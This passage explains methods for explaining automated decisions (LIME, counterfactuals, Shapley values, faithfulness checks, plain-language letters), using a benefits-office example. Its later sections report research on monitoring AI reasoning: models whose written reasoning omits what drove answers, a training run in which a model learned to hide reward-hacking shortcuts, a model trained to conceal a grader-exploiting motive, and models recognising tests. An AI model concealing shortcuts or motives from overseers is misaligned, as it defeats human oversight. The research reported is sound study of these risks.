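LIME is often most useful to the people who build or inspect a system. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time on messages it had not seen, but LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.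 The program had learned a coincidence in its training data and would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

LIME looks less suitable for a letter to a claimant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is too irregular even close to the case, no simple table may describe it faithfully, though the program can estimate how good the fit is. Two runs can also sample different variants and so may give different reasons for the same decision, and an office that sent out both sets would have trouble defending either. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that the procedure contains sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

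### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that alters the outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, doubted that lay people could use simplified local models. They proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells her that it would have agreed if she had earned £45,000. She doesn't need to know how the model works.

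To find such a statement, a program looks for altered data that would produce the desired result while staying as close as possible to the person's real data. Wachter and colleagues write the search like this:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ the altered data, f(x′) the score the model would give the altered data, and y′ the score she wants. The first part of the formula is large when the altered data miss that target. The second part, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered data are from the real data. The number λ (lambda) sets how much hitting the target matters, and the program keeps raising it until the score is close enough. This search adjusts the data and keeps the model's internal weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data.

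The hard part is deciding what counts as close. Is £1,000 more income a bigger change than one year in age? Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people:

d(x, x′) = sum over every input k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, the median distance between people's values and the median value. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes differ widely. Adding up the differences without squaring them also tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, and such answers are easier to communicate.

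Their test on law students shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, and the program looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distances, it produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4, and values for race that were neither of the two in the data. When the researchers allowed only the two real values for race and used the distance above, the answers became sensible. For example, one student would have had an average prediction with an exam score of 34 instead of 39.

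For both of the black students Wachter and colleagues show, however, the program's counterfactual included being white. No one could act on that, but it revealed that the prediction depended on race. The researchers stress that race may still have affected a decision even if a counterfactual leaves it out, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which the result depends.

The benefits office has only eight cases, so it can look up the answers without a search program. For the claimant with 65 points, these are the single changes:

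| If the claimant… | Her score would be | Would the office investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| had reported income on time | 25 | No |
| had not changed address | 35 | No |
| were not self-employed | 60 | Yes |

Either of the first two changes would have been enough. The suggested distance formula can't show which is smaller, because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for a yes-or-no input whenever one answer is more common than the other. The office would have to decide whether reporting on time is a smaller change than staying at the same address.

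### Which change to tell the claimant

Arguably, the office should mention only the late report. She can report on time in future, and under the current formula nobody who reports on time scores more than 25. It would be unreasonable to ask her not to move, since she may have moved because her landlord sold the flat or because she was leaving a violent partner.

Besides advising people about the future, a counterfactual can help them understand a decision and give them grounds to contest it, according to Wachter and colleagues. If the office has confused her with another tenant and she never moved, correcting the address would bring her score down to 35. But she will not think to check the address if the office mentions only the late report. The office should therefore tell her both facts, whether or not she could have changed them.

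The letter could separate the two purposes. It could first give both facts, as the GDPR seems to require, and invite her to correct any mistake in the records. It could then say that reporting on time would keep her from being selected under the current rules, without suggesting that she should have stayed where she was.

The same distinction matters for facts that nobody can change, such as age or ethnic origin. The office's program can reasonably ignore them when looking for advice to give, since telling people to be younger is useless and insulting, but it must include them when looking for grounds on which people could contest a decision. An office that had excluded race from the law-school search would not have found that race mattered.

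Some changes are possible but require too great a sacrifice. The claimant could give up self-employment, and in another system that might lower her score enough to matter. An office that recommended it would be pushing people out of work to lower a score. Before writing any letters, the office should go through its inputs and decide which changes it is willing to recommend. Caseworkers and claimants' advisers would probably judge this better than the software company.

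Advice about the future also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the formula will stay the same. If the office tells people that reporting on time will protect them and then changes the points, someone who followed its advice may be investigated anyway, so the letter should say that the rules can change. The second is that one fact can change while everything else stays the same. Wachter and colleagues' method treats inputs as independent, but a move can cause a late report, for example because the form went to the old address. Such links between inputs matter when the claimant is planning what to do next, though not when she is checking her file for mistakes.

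A decision based on hundreds of inputs may also have too many counterfactuals to list, because dozens of different small changes might each have been enough to change it. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, since the closest may involve a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change. The office then has to choose which ones to send, and it could leave out the most embarrassing. An auditor should therefore see how the office chooses and compare its selection with the full set.

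### Which method answers which question

With a readable model, the office doesn't have to approximate the calculation, but an official still has to decide how to credit the 20 points for the combination and which changes to mention. A language model could write a fluent reason for any of these decisions, but somebody would have to test whether that reason reflected the calculation.

| Method | Question it answers | Answer for the claimant with 65 points | What the office has to choose |
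|---|---|---|---|
| Points table or additive model | How does the system calculate a score? | 10 + 20 + 10 + 5, and 20 more for a late report and a move together | Which inputs and combinations to allow |
| Rule list | What condition led to the investigation? | She reported late and moved | How long the list may be |
| Shapley values | How did each fact contribute to the difference between her score and the reference? | Late report 30, move 20, self-employment 5, compared with a claimant who scores 10 | The reference case |
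| LIME | Which facts matter most for cases like hers? | Late report 36, move 26, self-employment 5, if each difference cuts a case's weight to a quarter | How wide the neighbourhood is, and how many inputs to show |
| Counterfactual | What would have led to a different decision? | Reporting on time, or not moving | What counts as a small change, and which changes to mention |

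## Checking that an explanation is true of the system

An explanation can convince people without being true. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to the person reading it. The letter that gives the claimant's self-employment as the reason is plausible but unfaithful. LIME, by contrast, showed that a program was sorting messages about religion by the word "Posting". That explanation was faithful, but it seemed absurd because the program itself was flawed.

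If the office asks claimants whether a letter makes sense, it measures only plausibility. Experts also judge only plausibility if they approve the reasons because they would have given the same ones. To test faithfulness, somebody has to check the letter's reasons against how the system behaves.

### Changing an input

An explanation of one case implies how the system would treat other cases, so a tester can check the explanation by running them. The letter that gives self-employment as the reason for the investigation implies that changing that input from 1 to 0 would end it, but the claimant would still score 60.

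The tester should also change the inputs that the letter leaves out. A letter that mentions only the late report is true but incomplete, because removing the change of address would also end the investigation.

Changing one input at a time can miss reasons when either is enough without the other. With a threshold of 20 instead of 50, the office would still investigate the claimant if she had reported on time or if she had not moved. A careless tester would conclude that neither fact mattered, but changing both lowers the score to 15, which shows that they did. The tester therefore has to try combinations, or a sample of them if there are many inputs. A model may also produce odd results for altered cases that are unlike any in its training data.

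### Why 40 and 30 are both correct

Removing the late report lowers the claimant's score by 40 points, but its Shapley value was 30. The two numbers measure different things, so the difference is not an error in the explanation, though a tester might take it for one.

The 40 includes all 20 points for the combination of a late report and a move, while the 30 includes only half of them.

| Number | What it measures | A sentence it would justify |
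|---|---|---|
| 40 | The effect of changing this one fact | "If you had reported your income on time and nothing else had been different, your score would have been 25 instead of 65." |
| 30 | This fact's share of the difference from a reference case | "Your score is 55 points above that of a claimant with nothing unusual on file. We attribute 30 of those points to your late report." |

The office would be wrong to write "Reporting on time would have saved you 30 points" or to present the effects of single changes as shares of the score. Those effects are 40 points for the late report, 30 for the move and 5 for self-employment. They add up to 75, although only 55 points separate her from the reference claimant, because the sum counts the 20 points for the combination twice.

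A fair test has to match what the explanation claims. To check the contribution of 30, the tester would recalculate the score, changing the inputs in each of the six possible orders, and confirm that the contributions add up to 55.

### Comparing methods on the same case

Another check is to explain the same decision in several ways and compare the results. A simple measure of agreement is the share of top reasons that two explanations have in common. For the claimant with 65 points, the late report and the move are the top two reasons under both LIME and Shapley values, so agreement is 100%. But if the Shapley calculation starts from a reference claimant who has also moved, its top two reasons are the late report and self-employment, and agreement with LIME drops to 50%.

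In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) used measures of this kind to compare six explanation methods across six kinds of model and four datasets. The methods often disagreed. The data scientists they studied tended to settle such conflicts with improvised rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method. An office that did the same could end up sending whichever reasons its software happened to produce.

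When two methods give different results, the tester should first check whether they measure different things, as with the 40 and the 30. If they measure the same thing, at least one of the results is a poor approximation. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIME and SHAP both rely on a model's outputs for artificial cases and can both be wrong for that reason.

### Repeating the explanation, and using a known model

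Some programs rely on random samples, so a tester should run them several times on the same case. Suppose the office's software saves time by trying one random order of changes instead of all six. Half the time it will credit the late report with 20 points and the move with 30, and the rest of the time it will credit them with 40 and 10. Two claimants with identical files could then receive letters giving different main reasons. With 100 random orders, the figure for the late report would usually land between 28 and 32, which is close enough for a letter.

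Stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness, however. A program that blames self-employment every time is perfectly stable.

The most direct check is to use a model whose workings the tester already knows. She can write a formula, hide it from the explanation program and compare the program's explanation with the formula. A good test includes an input that the formula ignores but that often accompanies a late report in the invented records. If the program attributes points to that input, its explanation reflects the records rather than the formula. Passing such a test is reassuring, but a real model may be much more irregular than a formula written for a test.

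### When a language model explains itself

Suppose the office replaced its formula with a language model that read each file, recommended whether to investigate and wrote out its reasons. The reasons would be fluent. Nobody could check them by adding up points, but a tester could still change an input to test them.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether the reasoning a model gives for an answer reflects what drove it. In one experiment, they gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and supported it with plausible reasoning that almost never mentioned the pattern. Such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks.

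Developers train later models to solve problems by writing long reasoning before they answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested whether this makes the reasoning more faithful. They added a cue to each question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. When the model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did so in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training.

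That is a large improvement, though it leaves four in ten cases unexplained. The figure depends heavily on the test. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used different hints and got 39% for the same model. These tests can find only the influences researchers thought to plant. For many newer models, companies show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so an outside tester is partly judging the summary.

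The newest evidence points to a different problem, which is that models may need to write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites the decline in monitoring that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. If models write less down, an overseer can read only a true but partial account of their work.

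Models also differ in how well they can control what appears in their reasoning. This matters because a model with this ability could leave out whatever an overseer is looking for. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outscores all current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the test did not yet exist.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the broader property monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

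### Google's accidental penalty

Developers can also make written reasoning less faithful by mistake. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a good grade without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. Developers may penalise such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which this penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

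A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. The figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) suggest that this one mostly learned to write about them less:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

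The solutions contained more signs of shortcuts than before, even though open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. An overseer who read only the reasoning could have concluded that shortcuts had become less common.

A similar run at Google helps identify the cause. In that run, the grading process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The two runs are limited evidence because the affected one was small and did not produce a model that Google released. Even at the end of the affected run, the reasoning mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so reading it was still useful.

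Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A benefits office could make the same mistake without a language model. If managers marked down every letter that mentioned a change of address, staff would soon stop mentioning it, but the formula would still add the points.

### Translating internal activity into text

Because a model's written reasoning can leave things out, researchers have tried to read its internal activity directly. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information from one stage of the calculation to the next. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these numbers into ordinary sentences.

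Nobody has a correct translation to compare the sentences with. The researchers got round this by requiring a return journey:

1. They take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. A modified copy of that model, the verbaliser, turns the activation into a short text.
3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the original numbers.
4. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt numbers come closer to the originals.

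In symbols, training reduces this error:

Error = average over many activations h of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here V(h) is the text the verbaliser writes, R turns the text back into numbers, and the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. The researchers convert the error to a scale on which guessing the average activation every time scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

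The two copies could develop a private code, so a good score does not guarantee that a translation is accurate or even readable. In some early experiments, the text turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. They then checked for such a code by paraphrasing the translations, shuffling their points and putting them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well with the altered texts, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

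### How researchers check the translations

The checks resemble those for a benefits letter. One is to change an input. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The translation suggested that the model was already preparing to end the next line with "rabbit". They rewrote the translation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to the model's activations. When they made this change strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, but even that would be hard to explain if the translation had nothing to do with the model's plan.

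They also compared methods. In one test, they made a calculation tool return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate technique that traces how parts of the model affect one another supported this account. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another tool for such comparisons, the "J++ lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation.

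A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the translations of several neighbouring words than if it appears only once. Claims about a text's general theme are more reliable than claims about its details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentioned.

To run a test with a known answer, Anthropic used a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed errors in the programs that grade AI answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and concealed this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor using the translations identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data used to implant it. Auditors with other tools succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

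This is a clear advance on the older tools, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on where in the model the researchers looked. Translations from a later stage of the calculation mentioned some of the odd behaviours but not the grading errors that connected them. The choice of stage therefore affects which reasons appear, as the choice of reference case does for Shapley values.

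### Useful for investigation, not yet a main defence

The translations are most valuable when they reveal something nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect faulty training examples. They then found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. These examples are better evidence than the translations, but the researchers might not have looked for them otherwise.

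Translations can also reveal signs that a model is treating a situation as a test, and it may behave differently when it does. Anthropic found such signs in 26% of cases on a popular set of programming problems, but in under 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the models' written answers never mentioned being tested.

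These percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers translated activations at only 50 randomly chosen points in each response. In a simulated blackmail scenario, the translations showed fewer signs of this awareness than the model's own written reasoning did, because the relevant passage was a small part of a long answer. Translating every activation would take a lot of computation, since each description is hundreds of words or word fragments long.

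False claims are a more serious limitation. A reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but can't check a claim about what the model was planning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by independent methods before relying on them fully.

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey reports that translation into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but his team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That seems right, because the method can invent details and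 miss what it is meant to detect. A suspicious translation is still a good reason to investigate, but an investigation shouldn't end just because the translations look reassuring.

### Overseeing the explanations

Whoever supplies an explanation may shape it to look good, so explanations need oversight as much as the systems they describe. Anthropic has released its code and some trained translators for models that anyone can download, so outsiders can repeat the checks on those models. Testing translations of Claude's activity would require access that only Anthropic can give.

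The auditor at the benefits office should be able to examine both the formula and the program that produces the reasons. For each letter, the log would have to record the version of that program, the reference case and the reasons the program produced. She could then draw letters at random, rerun each case on the version of the formula in use that day, and change both the facts the letter mentions and those it omits.

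The testing need not take long. If she tests 200 letters and finds no false reason, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all the letters contain one. The calculation holds only if she picks the letters herself, because an office that chose them could leave out those with false reasons.

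## Writing an explanation for lay readers and testing whether they can use it

After an auditor has checked the benefits office's reasons for investigating the claimant who has 65 points, someone still has to turn those reasons from a list of numbers into a letter she can act on.

### Two letters about the same score

An office in a hurry might copy the numbers into a standard text:

> Our risk-assessment system selected your claim for review because your risk score of 65 was above the threshold of 50. The main factors were late income reporting (+30), a change of address (+20) and self-employment (+5). If you had reported your income on time, your score would have been 30 points lower. A person is always involved in the process. Information about appeals is on our website.

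The sentence about timely reporting is false because it gives the late report's share of the score as the effect of reporting on time, when that effect is actually 40 points. The sentence about a human is misleading because nobody at the office looks at the score before an investigation opens. The rest is true but hard to use. She cannot tell which report was late, and she may spend her time disputing the self-employment, which made no difference.

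A better letter, dated 19 March, might read:

> We are checking your benefit claim. This does not mean that you have done anything wrong. We will keep paying you while we check.
>
> A computer program chose your claim, and nobody here looked at it first. The program chose it because our records show both of these things:
>
> - You reported your income late. Your January form was due on 7 February and reached us on 19 February.
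> - You changed address on 24 February.
>
> If either of these had been missing from our records, the program would not have chosen your claim. It also used the fact that you are self-employed, but that did not change the result.
>
> If our records are wrong, please call us on the number above. For example, you may have posted the form on time, or you may not have moved. Proof of postage or a rental agreement will help. If the correct facts would not have led to a check, we will stop it.
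>
> If our records are right but you think the check is unfair, you can object by writing to the Claim Checks team by 30 April. Someone who has the power to stop the check will reply.
>
> Under our current rules, the program does not choose people who report their income on time. We may change these rules.
>
> Our website explains what the program is for, how often it is wrong and who has checked it. We can also post this to you.

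This letter gives two reasons because only those two facts could have changed the outcome. It mentions self-employment in a separate sentence because the Court of Justice held that people must be able to understand which of their data a system used. The claimant loses little by not seeing the scores, because the word "either" gives her information she would otherwise have to work out by subtraction, probably incorrectly.

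The dates matter because she can compare 7 February with her proof of postage, whereas she would have nothing to check "late income reporting" against. The office also gives the deadline as a date so that she doesn't have to work out when six weeks began. It invites her separately to correct a record and to object to a rule because many people would assume they have nothing to dispute if their records are accurate.

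The last paragraph responds to something lay people have asked for. *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?* (Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2024) reports on focus groups with 26 people about three invented apps, which gave investment advice, identified mushrooms and chose music. For the first two, where a mistake could be harmful, participants often wanted to know who had made the app, what data it relied on and whether an independent body had checked it. When the mushroom app advised against eating something, one participant asked who the "I" giving the advice was. Focus groups show what people say they want, which may differ from what they would use.

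The letter includes a telephone number so that readers can ask questions. In *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), one of seven people who tried a simulated loan system asked whether they could put questions to it. The seven were acquaintances of the researcher, so this is weak evidence, but the wish is natural. Whoever answers the telephone needs to see the same reasons that the program produced.

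### When a language model writes the letter

Only two of the benefits office's eight possible cases lead to an investigation, so staff can write two letters by hand and let ordinary software fill in the dates, without a language model. A system with hundreds of inputs produces far too many combinations for staff to write a letter for each, and organisations increasingly use language models to turn feature contributions into prose.

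Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested how accurately five language models explain unfavourable decisions to the people affected. They took 100 such decisions from each of four datasets, covering credit, promotion at work, remedial classes and admission to law school. Each model received the person's details and the three facts with the largest SHAP values, and wrote an explanation for that person. The researchers then used another language model to extract the claims from each explanation, and compared those claims with the original figures. They checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

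| Model | Direction of influence correct | Facts about the person correct | Order of importance correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 99.8% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 95.0% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 92.9% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 95.5% | 72.5% |

These percentages apply to single facts, but a letter contains several. If errors were independent, the best model would get at least one direction wrong in about 4% of letters with three reasons, and the worst model in about 64%. Newer models are probably more accurate, but an office that sends thousands of letters may be tempted to use a small, cheap one.

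Most of the errors would be hard for a reader to spot. In 86% of the cases where a model got the direction wrong, it presented a fact in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. GPT-4o mini made this error in 37 of 39 cases involving employees with one to five years' experience. The prediction system had counted that experience in their favour, but the language model treated it as a weakness on the grounds that longer experience suggests commitment. When all three facts favoured a student, two of the models sometimes invented a difficulty, such as past challenges for students who had never failed a class.

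GPT-4o mini also made these mistakes more often for women. It got the direction of the most important fact right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men, because having one to five years' experience triggered the error, and more women than men in the employment data were in that range. Hiding a person's sex from the model would therefore not fix the disparity.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) includes a credit-scoring explanation that would pass a casual reading. It attributes a borrower's high risk to her age, income and plan to start a business, although all three had lowered her risk. Of its four checkable claims, only the one about renting a home gets the direction of the effect right.

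Software can catch this kind of error. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a checker that extracts the value, direction and rank of each fact from the text, compares them with the SHAP table and returns any mismatch to the language model for correction. But this checker would probably accept the false sentence in the hurried letter, because 30 is the number in the table. The office has to run the altered case through its formula to catch that error.

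### True reasons that lead nowhere

A letter can give a true reason for a decision and still lead someone to do something that won't help. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family's assets are over the limit and it also owns a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualifies it. A language model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family spends the money and reapplies, the housing authority will still refuse it because of the home.

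Whether this can happen depends on the rules. For each case, an official can list the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. An explanation is useful only if it mentions at least one fact from every set, because any set it leaves out will still produce a refusal. At the benefits office's threshold of 50, the claimant has one set, made up of the late report and the move together, so correcting either is enough. At a threshold of 20, the late report and the move would be separate sets. Even if she proved that she had posted her form on time, the office would still investigate her because she had moved.

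Arunkumar V applied this test to 20 language models and seven sets of rules, including those for American food assistance, public housing and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, 92% to 99% of the leading models' explanations mentioned enough facts to make a different outcome possible, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. The leading models' average fell to 84% when a refusal had four or more independent reasons.

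Mentioning the right facts is also easier than giving the right advice. In another test, 13 models, most of them small, wrote explanations directly to the applicant. Depending on the model, only 8% to 56% of the explanations proposed changes that would have reversed the refusal if followed exactly. The cases were artificial combinations of facts, so these percentages don't measure how often the advice would work for real applicants.

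Asking a second language model to check the letter helps only if the office asks the right question. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to 84% to 89% of explanations and barely distinguished useful ones from useless ones. The strongest of the three did very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. An office that has the formula can do better still by calculating every reason itself and giving the model the full list. Arunkumar V recommends that benefit letters name every reason, or at least tell people that more than one applies.

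### Does the office owe the public more than reasons?

The better letter explains one decision, but not why moving house should count against anyone or why the office uses a scoring program at all. Scholars disagree about how much of this the public needs to hear and what purpose explaining it should serve.

One argument for giving the public reasons and little else is based on perceived legitimacy, people's view that decisions and those who make them are worthy of acceptance. The office would publish its reasons for adopting the program and for the goals it set, explain individual decisions in plain language, and name whoever is responsible. Auditors and researchers could see more, but the public would not get the code, the training data or the minutes of every meeting.

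Publishing everything could backfire. Officials who know that the public is watching may avoid asking basic questions or changing their minds. Readers may not find what matters in a mass of documents. People who cannot follow the code may suspect that the real code is somewhere else, and people who see how an office makes decisions may be disappointed by how muddled the process is. A statement of reasons, by contrast, is short enough to read, and giving one shows some respect for the person affected.

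Officials may invent respectable reasons for a decision after making it. Knowing that they will have to justify a decision may make conscientious officials think harder beforehand, but it doesn't stop others from sending the letter that falsely gives self-employment as the reason. People could accept that letter as readily as an honest one, and so see the decision as legitimate even if it isn't.

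Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, wants explanations to give citizens power over the system, including the power to reject it. She accepts that counterfactual explanations help people get what they want. But people who learn only what to change have to take the advice on authority, and whoever selects the advice gains influence over how they live. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to stop drinking or move house if they want to keep their child. The parents could hardly refuse, even if they saw no connection between the advice and the child's safety. Such advice also presents the outcome as the parents' failing and leaves the rule unquestioned.

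Pamuk argues that governments owe the public a "system-level justification". Officials would have to explain why they set up the system, what goal they gave it, which errors they chose to tolerate and who gains or loses. She does not think opening up the model is enough, because most citizens would then depend on experts to interpret it, and many of those experts work for the companies that build such systems.

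Her clearest case is the formula that the British government used to award school-leaving grades after it cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. Telling these students how to improve their rankings would have been useless. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep each school's results in line with its past ones, which let the public trace the unfairness to a choice. Protests followed, and two senior officials resigned. The explanation worked by Pamuk's standard, even though the outcome badly damaged perceived legitimacy.

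Pamuk's account of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses to assess reports about children at risk, is less conclusive. The county published a great deal about the tool and commissioned outside evaluations, yet researchers still disagree about whether it is biased. She thinks officials still need to publicly defend the trade-offs they made. This would help people decide whether they approve of those trade-offs, but it could not settle a factual dispute about error rates.

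Pamuk's objection applies only weakly to the benefits office's sentence about what would have changed the result, because the claimant needs that sentence to correct a wrong record. The objection applies more strongly to advice on how to behave in future. Reporting income on time is a modest request, but the office should not give such advice instead of defending its rule.

The web page mentioned in the letter could provide that defence. The office would repeat the error figures from its register entry, admit that most checks find nothing wrong, and explain why it still prefers the program to random selection. It would then have to justify why the program counts a change of address. If it could not do so in words the public understood, it would have good reason to reconsider the rule.

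### What 8,860 readers did with four explanations

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, ran an experiment to test whether ordinary people can use an explanation to tell a good decision from a bad one. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) recruited 8,860 adults online and showed them all the same five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined they were the applicant and accepted or challenged each decision. They knew the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for correct answers.

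The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four kinds of explanation:

- Data only: all the information available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants.
- Main factors: only the information that the algorithm had considered, how important each item was and whether it helped or harmed the application.
- Combined: the main factors, together with their sources and averages.
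- Combined with rule: the same again, plus the exact rule that the algorithm had applied.

Two of the five decisions were right. In a third, the lender's data included a debt collection account that the applicant did not have. In the other two, the data were correct but the algorithm's logic was flawed. It refused one applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, despite an income of £180,000, and refused another without taking into account an income of £280,000.

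The table shows the share of readers in the data-only group who judged each decision correctly, and how many percentage points higher or lower that share was in each of the other groups.

| Decision | Data only | Main factors | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepted | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Rightly refused | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refused because of wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
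| Refused because of one factor alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refused without considering relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Readers confident that they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

Telling people how the algorithm worked made them worse at noticing when it had worked badly, but more confident that they could challenge it. They had taken in the explanation. In the data-only group, 67% could identify the most important factor in a decision, and the share was 16 to 18 percentage points higher in the other groups, which were also more likely to think they had enough information.

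Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The first is that errors stand out more when there is less to read. This might be why a false debt collection account was slightly easier to spot in the main-factors table, which had fewer rows than the data-only table. The second is that describing the logic encourages people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule, when they should be asking whether the rule makes sense. The results for the two combined explanations support this, since only one of them included the rule and they were otherwise identical. Adding the rule reduced correct judgments of the three wrong decisions by 2, 12 and 5 points and left judgments of the right ones unchanged.

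The experiment was not designed to prove either hypothesis, and there are other possibilities. The data-only table put the applicant's income beside the average for past applicants, which drew attention to information the algorithm had ignored. Everyone could see the income in the applicant's profile, but the other explanations left it out. The wording of the rule may also have been a problem. In the messages reproduced in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), one rule refers to "less than 0.5" debt collection accounts where a person would have written "none".

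The experiment also had no group without an explanation, because the researchers thought that asking people to judge a decision they knew nothing about would not be informative. The results therefore show how the four explanations rank, but not whether any of them is better than none. Three of the five decisions were wrong, presumably a much higher share than at most lenders. With fewer wrong decisions, the average loss of accuracy would be smaller, but it would still fall on the people the lender had wrongly refused.

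This result raises a concern about the better letter, which comes close to stating the rule when it tells the claimant that neither fact alone would have led to a check. She needs that information, so the office should keep it in the letter. But she may then confirm that she reported late and moved, and conclude that the check must be fair. The invitation to object even if the records are right is meant to counter this, but the office would have to test whether it does.

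### Decisions with and without explanations

Researchers have used no-explanation groups to study a related question, whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options and researchers could count the correct answers.

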